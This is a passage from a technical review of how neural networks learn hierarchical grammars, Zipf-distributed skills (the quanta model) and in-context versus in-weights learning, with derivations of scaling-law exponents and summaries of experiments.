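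Cagnetta and colleagues used a deeper tree, with L = 4, s = 2, v = 24 and m = 6. Their transformers received 128 new examples at each training step, so the number of steps was proportional to the amount of data. The researchers calculated the best possible loss for predictors that use the final 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens, including the one to be predicted. The transformer's loss moved from one of these values to the next. The predicted exponent for this grammar is about 0.39, and the formula matched the fall in loss for several combinations of v and m.

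A falling loss does not prove that the network has inferred any hidden symbols. To test this, the researchers altered the input in two ways and measured how much the network's last layer changed:

- They replaced a hidden symbol with a random one, which also changed all the tokens below it.
- They kept the hidden symbol but chose a new rule for it, which changed the tokens below it to a synonymous string.

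When the loss first dropped, the last layer responded only to the token just before the missing one. It later became sensitive to replaced hidden symbols, starting with those closest to the tokens and moving up one level at a time. When the network first began using a level, the last layer also responded to new rules at that level, but this response then almost disappeared. By the end, the network represented which hidden symbol was present and was largely insensitive to which synonym had expressed it.

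Cagnetta and Wyart had applied a similar test to convolutional networks, using the values of v, m and s in the table above. The networks became insensitive to synonyms at about the same training-set sizes at which the steps in the loss occurred.

Real language models predict every token in a sequence, not just the last. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer to do the same on 32-token sequences from a five-level RHM. The loss on the final token again passed through plateaus at the values calculated for successive levels of the tree. They also worked out how much each of the tree's 63 symbols contributed to the network's activity at each position.

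In the first layer, every second position represented the parent of the pair of tokens that had just ended. In the second layer, every fourth position represented the symbol above the last four tokens. A hidden symbol also stayed in the representation at later positions, where it was still useful for prediction. The third and fourth layers matched the levels of the tree less exactly. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

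### Unequal rules and varying trees

In the RHM, all rules are equally likely and the tree is regular, so the correlations between tokens fall in steps as the distance grows. The stages in learning might merely reflect these steps. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar model of data whose rules have very unequal probabilities. Transformers still learned it in stages, even though its correlations do not fall in steps.

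The researchers had the network fill in one missing token at a random position in sequences of 16 tokens drawn from four symbols. They compared it with belief propagation, an exact algorithm that passes probabilities up and down the known tree. They made "filtered" versions of the data by cutting the hierarchy at a chosen level. Tokens within a block below the cut were related as before, but different blocks were connected only through the root. For each version, a matching algorithm uses only the remaining correlations.

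Early in training on the full data, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of the algorithms for heavily filtered data. They then matched algorithms that included longer and longer correlations, and finally the exact algorithm. They matched in the probabilities of all candidates, not just the most likely one. In the related task of predicting the root, networks trained on filtered data and tested on full data were exactly as accurate as the algorithm that made the same mistaken assumption about the tree. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned the structure of their training data, although the researchers derived no formula for the number of examples needed.

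The stages can disappear when each symbol has very few rules. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) used two-level grammars in which a single setting controls how many of a symbol's rules have an appreciable probability. In "dense" grammars, where many rules do, transformers learned to use the last token's sibling after a number of steps proportional to v, and the other two tokens only after a number proportional to v³. With 48 symbols, the loss stayed on the plateau between these stages while the number of training steps grew about a thousandfold.

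In "sparse" grammars, where only a few rules per symbol matter, the loss fell in a single drop after a number of steps proportional to √v. The distant tokens were at least as informative as in the dense case, but the network learned to use them at the same time as the sibling. This fits the RHM formula, in which successive thresholds differ by a factor of m² and so move closer together as m shrinks. The experiments used only four-token sequences, and the researchers have not yet explained the v³ law.

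Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers on the grammars with varying trees from the previous section. With three levels, these grammars allow 1,872 tree shapes. Parley tested the networks on sentences in which every symbol had produced three others. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences had this shape. The loss still fell in stages, at values that Parley could calculate, and at each stage another hidden symbol appeared in the network's representation.

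The standard algorithm for sentences with an unknown tree first builds all possible hidden symbols from the tokens, then uses the rest of the sentence to rule out any that do not fit. The transformers in Parley developed a similar two-stage process. The most abstract symbols appeared in the middle layers, and later layers used them to refine the prediction. Parley does not establish how many examples each stage requires.

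### What a short context does to generated text

The highest levels of a hierarchy contribute little to the loss. In the table above, extending the context from 7 to 15 tokens reduces the average number of candidates only from 1.4 to 1.3. But a model that cannot use these levels may still make serious errors when it generates a long sequence. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) showed this for two other languages built on trees.

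Both languages use a broadcast process, in which each symbol in the tree influences its s children separately, down to the n tokens at the bottom. In the first language, every symbol is +1 or −1. A child copies its parent with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random value. If sρ² > 1, the root's value has a lasting influence, and a sequence tends to lean towards +1 or −1 overall.

Gaitonde and colleagues consider an ideal generator that produces the sequence block by block, basing each block only on the previous one. Each block looks right, but the overall direction gradually drifts, so the +1s and −1s largely cancel out over the whole sequence. In the true language, the variance of the sum of all tokens, divided by n, grows by a factor of sρ² with every level of the tree, but in the generated sequences it grows by this factor only with every level that fits into the context. The researchers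 compare the result to a long, ambiguous answer to a yes-or-no question.

They tested the prediction on transformers, using data with s = 3, ρ = 0.9 and eight levels, which gives 6,561 tokens. Since sρ² is 2.43, a context that falls four levels short should reduce the variance by a factor of about 35, up to a constant factor. The variance in the transformers' output closely matched the theory over a wide range of context lengths.

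In the second language, the symbols are colours, and a child never has the same colour as its parent. If there are enough children per symbol, the tokens in a block almost completely determine the hidden colours above them. A generator with limited context then produces blocks that imply contradictory hidden colours. A proof shows that, when there are many colours, the resulting sequence almost certainly fits no valid tree. In experiments with three colours and 4,096 tokens, transformers with short contexts almost never produced a valid sequence.

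A model that relies on context alone needs a context that grows in proportion to n to avoid these errors. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that a model that can write notes for itself can generate sequences with exactly the right probabilities using a working memory of order log n. The memory only has to hold the current position in the tree and the symbols along the path from the root to that position, and the path's length grows as log n.

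Transformers with such a memory and a context of 64 tokens came close to the true statistics of the 6,561-token language. In the colour language, models with a memory almost always produced valid sequences. However, the researchers had inserted the correct notes, including the hidden symbols, into the training data, so the models learned to use and update the notes but did not have to discover from the tokens alone which hidden symbols to record.

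## Skills needed with unequal frequency: the quanta model

In the RHM all rules are equally likely, and the power law in the loss comes from the levels of a tree. The quanta model instead ranks separate pieces of knowledge by how often a learner needs them. With more parameters or more data, the learner can learn more of the list, starting with the most frequently needed pieces. If the frequencies fall as a power law along the list, the loss falls as a power law too.

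### Memorising items of unequal frequency

The simplest version involves memory rather than skills. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) noted that the error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters eventually falls as P^(−1/2) or P^(−1), depending on the error measure. Large networks typically show exponents below 1/2, so Hutter looked for the simplest model with an unlimited number of things to learn.

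Each example in this model consists of an item, such as a word, and its label. The learner keeps a table of all the examples it has seen. It recalls the label of a familiar item and makes an error on a new one. If item k comes up with probability p_k, the expected error after P examples is

ε(P) = Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^P.

Each term multiplies the chance that item k comes up next by the chance that it was absent from all P examples.

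If there are m items and all are equally frequent, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−P/m). Suppose instead that the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution,

p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a)), with a > 0,

where k is the item's rank, counting from the most frequent. (Hutter writes α for a, and many studies of Zipf's law quote the whole exponent, 1 + a.) After P examples, the learner has probably seen the items with p_k well above 1/P and has missed most of those well below it. The boundary lies at a rank K proportional to P^(1/(1+a)). All the items beyond rank K have a combined frequency proportional to K^(−a), so

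ε(P) ∝ P^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 1, the exponent is 1/2. For a = 0.1, it is 1/11, so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data. Exponents below 1 depend on the long tail of rare items. If the frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls roughly as 1/P.

English word frequencies are close to a = 0, where the formula breaks down because the frequencies of an endless list could not add up to one. Hutter calculated the learning curve for the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appear only once. The curve was close to a power law at first, then fell faster because the vocabulary was finite. Label noise adds a minimum loss and a term that shrinks as P^(−1/2) or P^(−1), but does not change the exponent from the Zipf distribution.

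A table cannot generalise to unfamiliar inputs, and Hutter called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, but he believed it captures a true reason for scaling laws. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to practice in general, including aircraft production, where the labour needed per aircraft falls by the same fraction each time total output doubles. The paper derives the shape of a learning curve from how often different situations occur and how reliably learners master and forget them. The curve is exponential when the surroundings are uniform and follows a power law when there is a long tail of rare situations.

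### Three hypotheses about skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced the items in Hutter's table with skills. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", a language model has to be able to add, since memorising every possible sum would be very inefficient. To continue a conversation between two physicists, it has to know some physics. Michaud and colleagues call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. Their account consists of three hypotheses:

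- Many prediction tasks break down into a list of discrete quanta. A network either has or has not learned each of them, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. A larger network or training set therefore adds quanta further down the same list.
- The frequencies with which prediction calls for the quanta follow a power law.

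These hypotheses offer another way to reconcile abrupt new abilities with a smoothly falling loss. The network acquires each skill suddenly, but each one affects only a small share of the examples, and the average over thousands of them is smooth. The model takes the power law in the frequencies as given. (*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* tries to derive it from percolation theory, the physics of randomly forming clusters.)

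### From frequencies to exponents

Suppose that each example requires exactly one skill, and that an example requires skill k with probability

p_k = k^(−(1+a)) / ζ(1+a),

where the constant ζ(1+a) makes the probabilities add up to one. Let b be the loss on such an example before the network has learned the skill, and c the loss afterwards. (Michaud and colleagues write a for c and α for a.) If b and c are the same for all skills, a network that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of

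L_n = c Σ_{k≤n} p_k + b Σ_{k>n} p_k = c + (b − c) Σ_{k>n} p_k.

The loss would be c if the network had learned every skill, so the last term is the excess loss. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ (1/ζ(1+a)) ∫_n^∞ k^(−(1+a)) dk = n^(−a) / (a ζ(1+a)).

The excess loss is therefore proportional to n^(−a). With a = 0.4, the 10 most common skills cover about 69 per cent of all examples, the first 100 cover 87 per cent and the first 1,000 cover 95 per cent.

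The number of skills n depends on whichever resource is in short supply:

- **Parameters.** If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n = N/C skills. The excess loss falls as N^(−a).
- **Data.** Suppose a network learns a skill once the training set contains τ examples that need it. A set of P examples contains about P p_k of them for skill k, so the last skill learned is the one for which P p_n = τ. This gives n ∝ (P/τ)^(1/(1+a)), and the excess loss falls as P^(−a/(1+a)).
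- **Training steps.** If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k, a network learns n ∝ S^(1/(1+a)) skills in S steps. The excess loss falls as S^(−a/(1+a)).

For a = 0.4, the exponent is 0.4 for parameters and about 0.29 for data and steps. A network with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills, which multiplies the excess loss by 0.40. A network trained on ten times as much data learns only about 5.2 times as many skills, because each further skill is rarer than the last. This multiplies the excess loss by 0.52.

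The data exponent is the same as in Hutter's model, whose table needs only τ = 1 example per item. With a larger threshold, chance has less influence on which skills a network learns, so the learning curve is less noisy. The model also predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to confirm or refute this.

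The parameter exponent depends on how many parameters each skill needs, as well as on how often the skills are needed. The model assumes that every skill needs the same number of parameters. If skill k instead needed a number proportional to k^g, a network with N parameters would hold only about N^(1/(1+g)) skills, and the exponent would be a/(1+g). With a = 0.4 and g = 0.5, it would drop from 0.4 to 0.27.

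Assuming one skill per example makes the average loss a simple sum over skills. The sum still works if an example draws on several skills and each lowers its loss by a separate amount, but the loss on that example then falls in several small steps instead of one. The assumption of equal benefit matters less. If the loss before learning is −log p_k, as for a model that predicts each answer with its overall frequency, the excess loss gains a factor of roughly log n and is still close to a power law.

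### Multitask sparse parity

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues needed data with a known list of skills. Their dataset, multitask sparse parity, mixes many subtasks. Every input starts with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that 1 determines which subtask applies. The remaining bits are the task bits, and each subtask is to determine whether a particular few of them contain an odd or even number of 1s.

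A small example has three subtasks and five task bits. Subtask 1 uses task bits 1 and 4, subtask 2 uses bits 2 and 5, and subtask 3 uses bits 3 and 4. In the input 010 11001, the second control bit is on, so the answer depends on task bits 2 and 5. Both are 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. In the input 100 11001, the first control bit is on, so the answer depends on bits 1 and 4. These are 1 and 0, so their sum is odd and the answer is 1.

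Knowing only some of a subtask's bits doesn't help, because a missing bit can change the answer from odd to even. Solving one subtask also doesn't help identify which bits matter in another. The subtasks therefore represent separate, indivisible skills well.

The main experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, and each subtask used three of the bits. The subtask frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with a = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

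The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped steeply, usually earlier for more frequent subtasks. The average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law in the number of parameters, examples or training steps. The curve for parameters was the noisiest, possibly because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned.

The measured exponents did not quite match the predictions. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45, compared with a predicted 0.29. The time needed to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(−0.81) rather than 1/p_k, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. For small values of a, the data exponent was also well above the prediction. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to stopping each run at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned all the subtasks it could. The number of subtasks that networks eventually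 learned did grow approximately as P^(1/(1+a)).

The finite length of the list must also have made the curves steeper. With a = 0.4 and an endless list, going from 10 to 100 learned skills reduces a network's excess loss to 40 per cent of its previous value. With a list of 500, it reduces the excess loss to about 24 per cent, because there are no skills beyond the 500th to add to the loss.

### Versions that theorists can solve

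The order and timing of learning in multitask sparse parity are experimental findings, but theorists can calculate them in several later models. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies a simplified part of a transformer, a single matrix that stores many input–output pairs on top of one another. When the inputs follow a Zipf distribution, the error of the best storage schemes falls as a power law with exponent a in the width of the memory and a/(1+a) in the amount of data, as in the quanta model.

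Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An Exactly Solvable Model for Emergence and Scaling Laws*, treated each skill as a separate component of the function the network must learn. They found an exact solution for how a simplified model trains. With one fitted parameter, this solution reproduced the S-shaped learning curves of a real two-layer network on each subtask.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Scaling Laws in SGD Learning of Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a related result for two-layer networks trained on random inputs. The network learns to match the output of another two-layer network, whose hidden units contribute with weights that follow a power law. It learns each unit abruptly, but the total loss falls as a smooth power law. Every example depends on all the units, so the mechanism does not strictly require each example to use only one skill. Differences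 in the size of the units' contributions replace differences in frequency.

### How the optimiser shares out learning

The derivation for training steps assumes that a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

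It arises from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. In plain gradient descent, a skill's contribution to each update is proportional to its frequency, so the network learns a rare skill slowly from the start. Sign descent instead moves every parameter by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the directions, and the network learns almost nothing about the rare skill. Once the network has mastered the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes. The rare skill's gradient then determines the directions, and the network learns the rare skill at full speed. Adam, the optimiser used in both this experiment and that of Michaud and colleagues, behaves somewhere between gradient descent and sign descent.

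Liu and colleagues describe this competition with a "Resource model". Let u_k be the part of skill k that the network has not yet learned, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. Then

du_k/dt = −η p_k u_k / (Σ_j p_j u_j + w),

where η is an effective learning rate and w, which they write as N₀, represents capacity lost to noise. Each skill receives a share of a fixed capacity for change in proportion to its gradient p_k u_k. In their still simpler Domino model, skills follow one another in strict sequence.

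The equation gives two exponents for training steps. If w = 0, the shares always add up to the full capacity, so the network acquires skill at a constant total rate. The number of skills then grows in proportion to S, and the excess loss falls as S^(−a). If w is above zero, the sum in the denominator eventually becomes small compared with w. From then on, the network learns each skill at a rate proportional to its frequency, and the exponent returns to a/(1+a). For a = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 and 0.29. This competition may therefore partly explain why the curve that Michaud and colleagues measured is steep.

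Liu and colleagues observed clean one-after-another learning only for steep frequency distributions and for the first few skills. Learning curves were smoother otherwise. The same skills with the same frequencies can also produce different scaling laws in training steps, depending on the optimiser.

### Frequent positions in board games

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the quanta mechanism in AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. They used board positions as a rough proxy for skills. In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequency of a position fell as a power of its rank, with a total exponent between about 0.8 and 1.0.

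Even random play, with no human preference for certain openings, produces a Zipf distribution of positions. If every position allows B moves, then one move later there are B times as many possible positions, and each is B times rarer. A position's frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared the networks' evaluations with those of an exact solver. Larger networks did better overall, and the networks were most accurate on the most frequent positions. These are openings, which take the solver longest because almost the whole game remains to be played. The networks thus learned harder positions better because those positions came up more often. This strongly supports the hypothesis that frequency determines the order of learning.

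Other findings fit less well. The loss rose gradually with rank, whereas the quanta model predicts a jump at the last position a network has room for. Neumann and Gros suggest that positions are not independent skills. Taken literally, the measured frequencies correspond to values of a between −0.2 and 0, for which the model predicts no falling power law. Neumann and Gros also varied how randomly the program chose its moves after training. This changed both the exponent of the frequency distribution's tail and the exponent with which playing strength grew with network size. The two changed together, but not in the linear way the quanta model predicts.

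In Oware and Checkers, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. Players in these games remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple positions recur at the end of many games. In Oware, larger networks evaluated these endings better and the openings worse. The largest network first improved on openings during training, then partly forgot them. In the quanta model, by contrast, a larger network keeps all the common skills and adds rarer ones. Neumann and Gros suspect that the forgetting occurs because AlphaZero's training targets change as the program improves, which does not happen when a network learns from a fixed collection of text.

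### Limited data and a joint scaling law

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. As language models get larger, their loss on most individual tokens falls gradually. This could be because predicting each token depends on several skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Their search for quanta inside a small language model gave only a rough estimate of the skill frequencies. They also suggest that skills may depend on one another, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order in which a network learns them.

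A further weakness is that the original model treats parameters and data as separate limits. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, and developers can trade one resource for the other. In a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud revised the model so that the number of skills n(N, U) depends on both the number of parameters N and the number of unique training tokens U. The excess loss is still proportional to n^(−a). The number of skills grows in proportion to N when data is unlimited, and as U^(1/(1+a)) when parameters are unlimited.

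Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this idea for models that train repeatedly on the same limited text. The usual formula, called the Chinchilla law, adds separate terms for parameters and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β,

where E is the lowest possible loss and the other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. According to this formula, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In the experiments, large models benefited more. The quanta version places both resources inside one bracket:

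L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+a)))^a.

If N is small, the parameter term dominates the bracket and extra data has little effect, which matches the observed pattern. Xu and colleagues also propose an extended version, SoftQ, with a constant ρ that controls how sharply the limit shifts from one resource to the other:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+a)))^(a/ρ).

Setting ρ = 1 gives back the quanta version.

They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the training settings for each of the 20 combinations. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each formula. The largest model's loss on the smallest dataset was around 3.3.

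| Formula | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 results | Error at 400 million tokens, fitted only to smaller datasets | Error when fitted to another group's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta formula has one constant fewer than the Chinchilla law and about half its error. SoftQ fits better still, but Xu and colleagues chose its extra constant to improve the fit and did not derive it from the properties of skills. The fitted data exponent is 0.125, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.14, but a fourfold range of data is too narrow to determine an exponent reliably. The results are good evidence that parameters and data jointly limit a single quantity. That quantity need not be a number of discrete skills, since a smooth measure of what the network has learned could obey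 the same formula.

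## Bursty data and rare items: learning from context or storing in weights

In the quanta model, a network has to store every skill in its weights, and it does not learn the rarest ones. Large language models can also handle rare items without changing their weights. If a prompt gives a few examples of how to use an invented word, the model can often use the word correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. In-weights learning instead stores associations gradually, over many training examples.

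In-context learning surprised researchers when they first noticed it in a language model, GPT-3, because the model had been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Researchers had produced the ability before, but with specially designed data. They gave items new labels in every training sequence, so stored labels were useless and the network had to read the right one from the context.

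Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the statistics of natural data. Text is bursty, meaning that a word such as a rare surname may occur in very few documents but many times in each. Text also contains many rare words, and a word's meaning can change with context. For a rare word, the current document is often a better guide than anything a network could have stored in its weights. Training on ordinary text might therefore teach a network to use context, even if nobody intended it to.

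### An experiment with handwritten characters

To test this, Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class, and its label is a number that stays the same throughout training. A training sequence consists of eight images, each followed by its label, and a final query image. A 12-layer transformer has to predict the query's label.

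Suppose the Greek letter π has the label 812 and the Hebrew letter א has the label 35. The table shows the two kinds of training sequence and the two tests.

| Sequence | Eight labelled images in the context | Query | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training | Three of π (812), three of א (35), two of other characters | π | 812 |
| Non-bursty training | Eight characters drawn at random | π | 812 |
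| In-context test | Four each of two characters absent from training, one labelled 0 and the other 1 | One of these two | Its label in this sequence |
| In-weights test | Eight different characters from training, none of them π | π | 812 |

In the bursty sequence, a network can answer by finding the earlier drawings of π and copying their label, or by using the link between π and 812 stored in its weights. The three drawings of א prevent it from just choosing the most common label. In the non-bursty sequence, π appears among the eight random characters only about once in 200 cases, so the network nearly always has to rely on its weights.

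Stored labels are useless in the in-context test, because the characters are new and the experimenters reassign the labels 0 and 1 for every sequence. They compare only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing gives an accuracy of 1/2. In the in-weights test, the context doesn't help and the answer can be any of the training labels, so guessing is right about once in 1,600 attempts.

### What favours one kind of learning over the other

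Chan and colleagues first varied the share of bursty sequences. More bursty training data led to better in-context learning and worse in-weights learning. They then fixed the share at 90 per cent and changed other properties of the data:

- Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Rotated and mirrored characters raised the number to 12,800 and continued the trend. Some characters look the same after such a change, however, so a few images had more than one label.
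- Giving each class several possible labels also strengthened in-context learning. The label stayed the same within a sequence but could differ between sequences, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning within a document.
- Variation within a class had a similar effect. In-context learning was weakest when every class consisted of one unchanging image. It improved with random noise in the image, and tended to be stronger still with all 20 drawings. The researchers had not expected a harder recognition task to help, but the variation hampered in-weights learning more.

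Bursty data led to in-context learning only when there were also many classes. The architecture mattered too, since recurrent networks of similar size never rose above chance on the in-context test, even with the right data.

In all these experiments, networks that did well on one test did badly on the other. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, suggests that whichever kind of learning the network acquires first, in-context or in-weights, impedes the other. Both give the right answer on bursty sequences, so the first removes most of the error that would have driven the network to acquire the second. More classes and more variation slow down in-weights learning, while more copies of the query's class in the context speed up in-context learning.

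### Why a Zipf exponent near 1 allowed both

Language models clearly have both abilities. In the experiments so far, all classes were equally common, so Chan and colleagues next gave the 12,800 classes a Zipf distribution. They quote the whole exponent, so that a class's frequency is proportional to 1/rank when the exponent is 1. (This corresponds to a = 0 in the notation used for the quanta model.)

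The table combines their results with the share of examples that such a distribution assigns to common and rare classes.

| Zipf exponent | Ten most common classes | Classes beyond rank 100 | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 99% | In-context learning only |
| 1 | 29% | 48% | In-context learning, and the labels of common classes |
| 2 | 94% | 0.6% | Mainly the labels of common classes |

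With an exponent of 1, the common classes appear often enough for the network to store their labels quickly. But about half of the examples come from classes beyond rank 100, which are too rare to store in time, so the network can reduce its loss further by learning to use the context. With an exponent of 2, rare classes contribute almost nothing to the loss, so learning anything beyond the common labels barely reduces it.

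Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and warn that the best value may depend on how the network is trained. The balance was also imperfect, as the network never stored the labels of rare classes. When the researchers let it choose among all labels in the in-context test, it scored well above chance but often gave a label that was not in the context.

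### How a small network learns to copy a label

Reddy reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two attention layers and a small classifier that turns their output into a label. Random vectors grouped into classes took the place of the images, and there were only 32 labels. In-context learning appeared abruptly, at the moment when the two layers formed an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of an item and copies what came after it. For the query π, it works in four steps:

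1. The first layer connects each label to the token just before it, and so connects 812 to the drawing of π.
2. It copies a description of that drawing into an unused part of the label's representation.
3. The second layer compares the query with all these copied descriptions and finds the match at 812.
4. It copies 812 to the position of the query, where the classifier reads it.

Nothing in this procedure depends on having seen π before, so it also works for new characters.

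To explain the abruptness, Reddy reduced the network to three strengths, here called θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. They stand for how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding token, how strongly the second layer attends to a match, and how well the classifier recognises labels. With eight different labels in the context and 32 in total, the loss is

log(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′)),

where

z = θ₃(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 16),
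z′ = θ₃e^y/(e^y + 16),
y = θ₂e^(θ₁)/(e^(θ₁) + 8).

The 7 is the number of wrong labels in the context, and the 24 is the number of labels that do not appear there. All three strengths start at zero, where the loss is log 32, the value for a random guess among all labels. At this point only θ₃ affects the loss, because θ₂ has no effect while θ₃ is zero, and θ₁ has none while θ₂ is zero.

As θ₃ slowly grows, the network learns to guess among the eight labels in the context, and the loss falls towards log 8. The larger θ₃ becomes, the more θ₂ matters, and θ₁ begins to matter as θ₂ grows. The strengths θ₁ and θ₂ then increase rapidly, and the loss suddenly drops towards zero.

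The explanation implies that the slow phase of guessing is useful preparation. Reddy removed this phase by using only eight labels, so that every label appeared in every context and guessing among the labels in the context gave no advantage. Four of six runs of a simplified network then settled on a poor solution, and the full network also failed to learn reliably.

Reddy chose the three-strength model because it resembles the network's behaviour, and did not derive it from the full equations. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) gave such simplifications stronger theoretical support in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They proved that, on a broad class of copying and lookup tasks, a transformer that starts from suitable parameter values can be described by a handful of coordinates throughout training. They used these coordinates to prove that in-context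 learning depends on the statistics of the data. In experiments, training from other starting values approaches the same simple description, but this has not yet been proved.

### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps. They used only bursty sequences, so the context always contained the answer and the network never needed to store any labels. In-context learning still peaked and then faded while the training loss kept falling, so developers who watched only the loss would not have noticed the change.

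Deeper networks did not consistently keep in-context learning for longer. More classes made its decline more gradual, and a Zipf exponent of 1 only delayed it. The coexistence of in-context and in-weights learning that Chan and colleagues observed may therefore be temporary. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) preserved in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained, but the network then learned little or nothing in its weights. The only way they found to keep both was to stop training at the right time.

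Reddy saw no such decline, and suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise a finite training set. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found a decline in a network almost as small as Reddy's, a transformer with two attention layers. They trained it on sequences of only two labelled images and a query. By the end of training, the network had learned which label belonged to which character, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context, so pure memorisation had not replaced in-context learning.

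Suppose the context shows א with the label 812 and another character with the label 35, and the query is π, whose correct label is 812. The network cannot copy the label from a matching image, because the context contains no π. The trained network still chose the correct label in 98.7 per cent of such cases. When the correct label was missing from the context, it did barely better than chance. The researchers call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

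The hybrid and in-context learning use almost the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it. In the first layer, in-context learning links each label to the image before it, whereas the hybrid processes each label by itself. The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer but help each other build the second, a combination the researchers call "coopetition".

To test the cooperation, they trained a network on data with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. It learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly. This helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if the network later abandons it. The network begins to build the shared second layer, and in-context learning is the faster of the two ways to use it.

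The researchers then used a simple mathematical model of training to find a way to make in-context learning last. In the model, the faster strategy wins permanently unless the slower one eventually achieves a lower loss. In-context learning has a disadvantage in the original task because it must match two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid links each drawing to a fixed label. The researchers removed this disadvantage by placing the exact query image in the context, and in-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. Since they had changed only the data, long training does not inevitably cause the decline.

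### Repetition shortens the wait

Burstiness may favour in-context learning by helping the necessary attention pattern form before the network solves the task through in-weights learning. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied this using a task with T tokens, each consisting of d random numbers, where the answer is a fixed linear function of the last token alone.

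At first, attention is spread evenly over the T tokens, so the last token, which is the one that matters, has a weight of only 1/T and the network learns the function very slowly. Until the network has learned something about the function, it also cannot learn which token matters. Once it has learned a little, attention shifts towards the last token, the network learns the function faster, and the loss drops abruptly. The length of the plateau before this drop is roughly proportional to T√d.

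If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, its initial weight rises to B/T, and the plateau shrinks to

T√d/B.

A different kind of repetition also helps. If the same token takes the relevant position in a fraction p of all sequences, the length of the plateau is proportional to

T√d/√(p²d + (1 − p)²).

For d = 64 and p = 1/2, this makes the plateau about four times shorter. The network quickly learns the correct response to the repeated token, which draws its attention to the right position and helps it learn the rest of the function.

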